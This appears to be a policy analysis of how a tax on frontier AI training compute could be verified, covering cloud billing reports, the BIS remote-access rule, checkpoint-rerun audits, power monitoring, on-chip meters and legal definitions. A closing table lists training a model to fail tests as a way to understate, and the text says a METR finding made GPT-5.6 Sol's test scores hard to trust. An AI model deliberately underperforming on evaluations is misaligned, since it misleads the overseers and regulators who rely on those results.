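The best evidence that outside records deter cheating comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 people who had filed income-tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the rest alone. According to the working-paper version, people failed to report 0.3 per cent of income that a third party, such as an employer, had reported, and 37 per cent of income that no third party had reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so total evasion was only about 2 per cent.

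For the run above, the cloud company would report about 350 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.25 × 10^27 operations in that time, so a return showing 5 × 10^26 implies 40 per cent utilisation. A return showing half as much would imply 20 per cent, and the authority would want to know why a leading laboratory had used its chips so inefficiently.

But a developer could still claim 35 per cent and save $125 million. The Danish results probably overstate how well matching would work for compute, because an employer reports the wage that the government taxes, while a cloud company reports only one part of the calculation. The authority could reduce the problem by making the cloud company collect a provisional tax, as employers do with wages. If the law presumed 60 per cent utilisation, the developer would pay about $1,500 million and would have to show the authority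 its logs to get $500 million back.

The United States has no general system of cloud reports that a tax could build on. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Baker Botts. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)). Voluntary reports would be of little use for a tax, because the tax authority needs a compute figure for every taxpayer.

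The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put a stricter rule into effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year, less than a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP exemption. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers.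 So the government already expects companies to track smaller amounts of computing by some customers than a tax on frontier models would require.

The rule may not survive in court. BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. The House passed that bill in January, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November (Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*). A tax law could avoid the dispute by requiring the reports directly. It would also have to cover domestic customers, because most of the tax would come from American developers, while the 2024 proposal and the new rule deal with foreign customers.

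### Developers that own the data centre

Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, so no independent operator could report their chip-hours. If the developer in the example understated its compute as much as Danes understated their self-reported income, the government would lose $370 million. A listed company would probably understate less, because it has outside auditors and many employees who know what it trained. Cloud companies that rent out chips are not always independent of the developers either. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so all three gain when their customers' taxes are low.

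The authority could get other records from chip sellers and electricity companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper equates 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the run would draw about 100 megawatts and use some 350 gigawatt-hours, which a company could hardly hide from its electricity supplier.

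These records show that the chips were running but not what they were used for. A developer could save $100 million in tax by saying that a tenth of them had been used to answer customers' questions instead of for training. Ansari describes software that tells AI training apart from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its training, and it works less well when a run is spread over several cloud companies.

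### What an auditor could check

An auditor would start with the developer's logs, which record the model's size, the training data and the progress of the run. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The auditor could pick an interval at random, load the first checkpoint, repeat the declared training and check whether the result closely matched the next checkpoint. The two would not match closely if the developer had declared only half of its tokens. At the 2024 prices used earlier, repeating 1 per cent of the run would cost about $3.5 million.

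An auditor who reruns declared training catches false descriptions of it, but not training the developer left out. To find omitted training, the auditor would need the developer's total chip-hours and would check that the declared work accounted for all of them.

Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits of AI companies, and California's AB 1405 with a register of AI auditors. Such a register could help a tax authority find auditors who can read training logs. But checking a FLOP count is a different job from checking a company's safety practices, and because hundreds of millions of dollars depend on the count, the authority should choose and pay the auditors itself.

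Better hardware could eventually make some of this unnecessary. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips, including these:

| Mechanism | What the tax authority would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours for each customer | Deployable now |
| Customer identity checks | Who is behind an account | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Deployable now, for rough detection |
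| Software that classifies work | Whether the chips are training a model | Deployable now with honest customers |
| Meters on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research |

A secure meter on the chip would be the most useful, because it would settle disputes about how much of the chip's capacity was used. H100 chips already have counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, so a tax that began now could not rely on them until the 2030s.

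Even a meter that counted every operation correctly could produce the wrong tax, because developers often save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Repeating the whole prediction step adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. Measured compute would rise by a third, and the tax on the same model would rise from $1,000 million to $1,333 million. The European guidelines exclude these repeated operations, so the developer would still need to report them separately.

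### What the law would have to define

Failed runs are likely to cause disputes. If a fault destroys three days of the 146-day run, the developer has used about $20 million worth of taxable compute for nothing. Exempting lost work would be fair, but a developer could call a run a failure and still use the model to generate training data for the next one. Taxing all compute as the developer uses it would be harsher but much easier to check, and it would settle most arguments about experiments.

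When a developer builds on an existing model, a tax could count the same compute twice. The Commission adds the compute behind any existing weights to the new model's total. A tax could do the same and give credit for tax already paid, but it would have to apply any exemption only once to the whole chain of models. Otherwise a developer could build a model in five stages of 10^26 FLOP each and claim the exemption for every stage.

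The law also has to specify what counts as an operation. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, so switching wouldn't change the tax. The American export rule multiplies operations by the number of bits, and a tax on that basis would fall by half. Counting them equally seems better, because the tax is meant to track what the model can do, and using fewer bits doesn't make it less capable. The law should also cover whole-number arithmetic, which the term "floating-point operation" leaves out.

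When several companies train a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider but decides case by case. A tax authority would be safer making every partner liable for the whole bill, so that the group couldn't avoid the tax by appointing a coordinator with no money. When one company splits a run across several sites, the authority could add up the reports from all the data centres under the company's taxpayer number. The new export rule similarly combines linked data centres that share work.

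A developer could also train abroad, where the authority cannot compel the operator to report. European law covers foreign developers that put a general-purpose model on the European market and requires them to appoint a representative there before doing so. Lawmakers could make that representative liable for the tax, but this would miss models the developer used only abroad.

### Cost, secrecy and the alternatives

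Collecting the tax with twenty specialists at $500,000 each and $10 million of computing would cost 2 per cent of the tax on this one run. Extending the tax to small biological models would be much worse value, because a $4 million bill could take almost as much work to check.

Loss of secrecy may be a bigger problem. The design-based method reveals the size of the model and its training data, which developers guard closely. American law already makes it a crime for tax officials to disclose returns, but that wouldn't deter a spy. Checkpoints are especially sensitive, because anyone who stole the final one would have the model. Auditors should rerun training on the developer's own machines and take no copies. Researchers have proposed cryptographic methods that would prove what a developer trained without revealing the details, but Ansari places them among the least mature mechanisms.

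| | Training FLOP | Tokens sold | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent record | Cloud company's, if the developer rents | Customer's invoice | Tester's results |
| Can an inspector measure again? | Only samples of the run | No, but can compare invoices | Yes, while the weights exist |
| Easiest way to understate | Claim low utilisation or relabel training | Move the work in-house | Train the model to fail |

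Tokens sold are the easiest to check, because the buyer has its own record and usually wants to deduct the full cost from its profits. Test scores are hard to trust, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the tests are easy to repeat. The methods for counting FLOP can also give different totals, but an auditor with the logs and the chip-hours can usually find out why.
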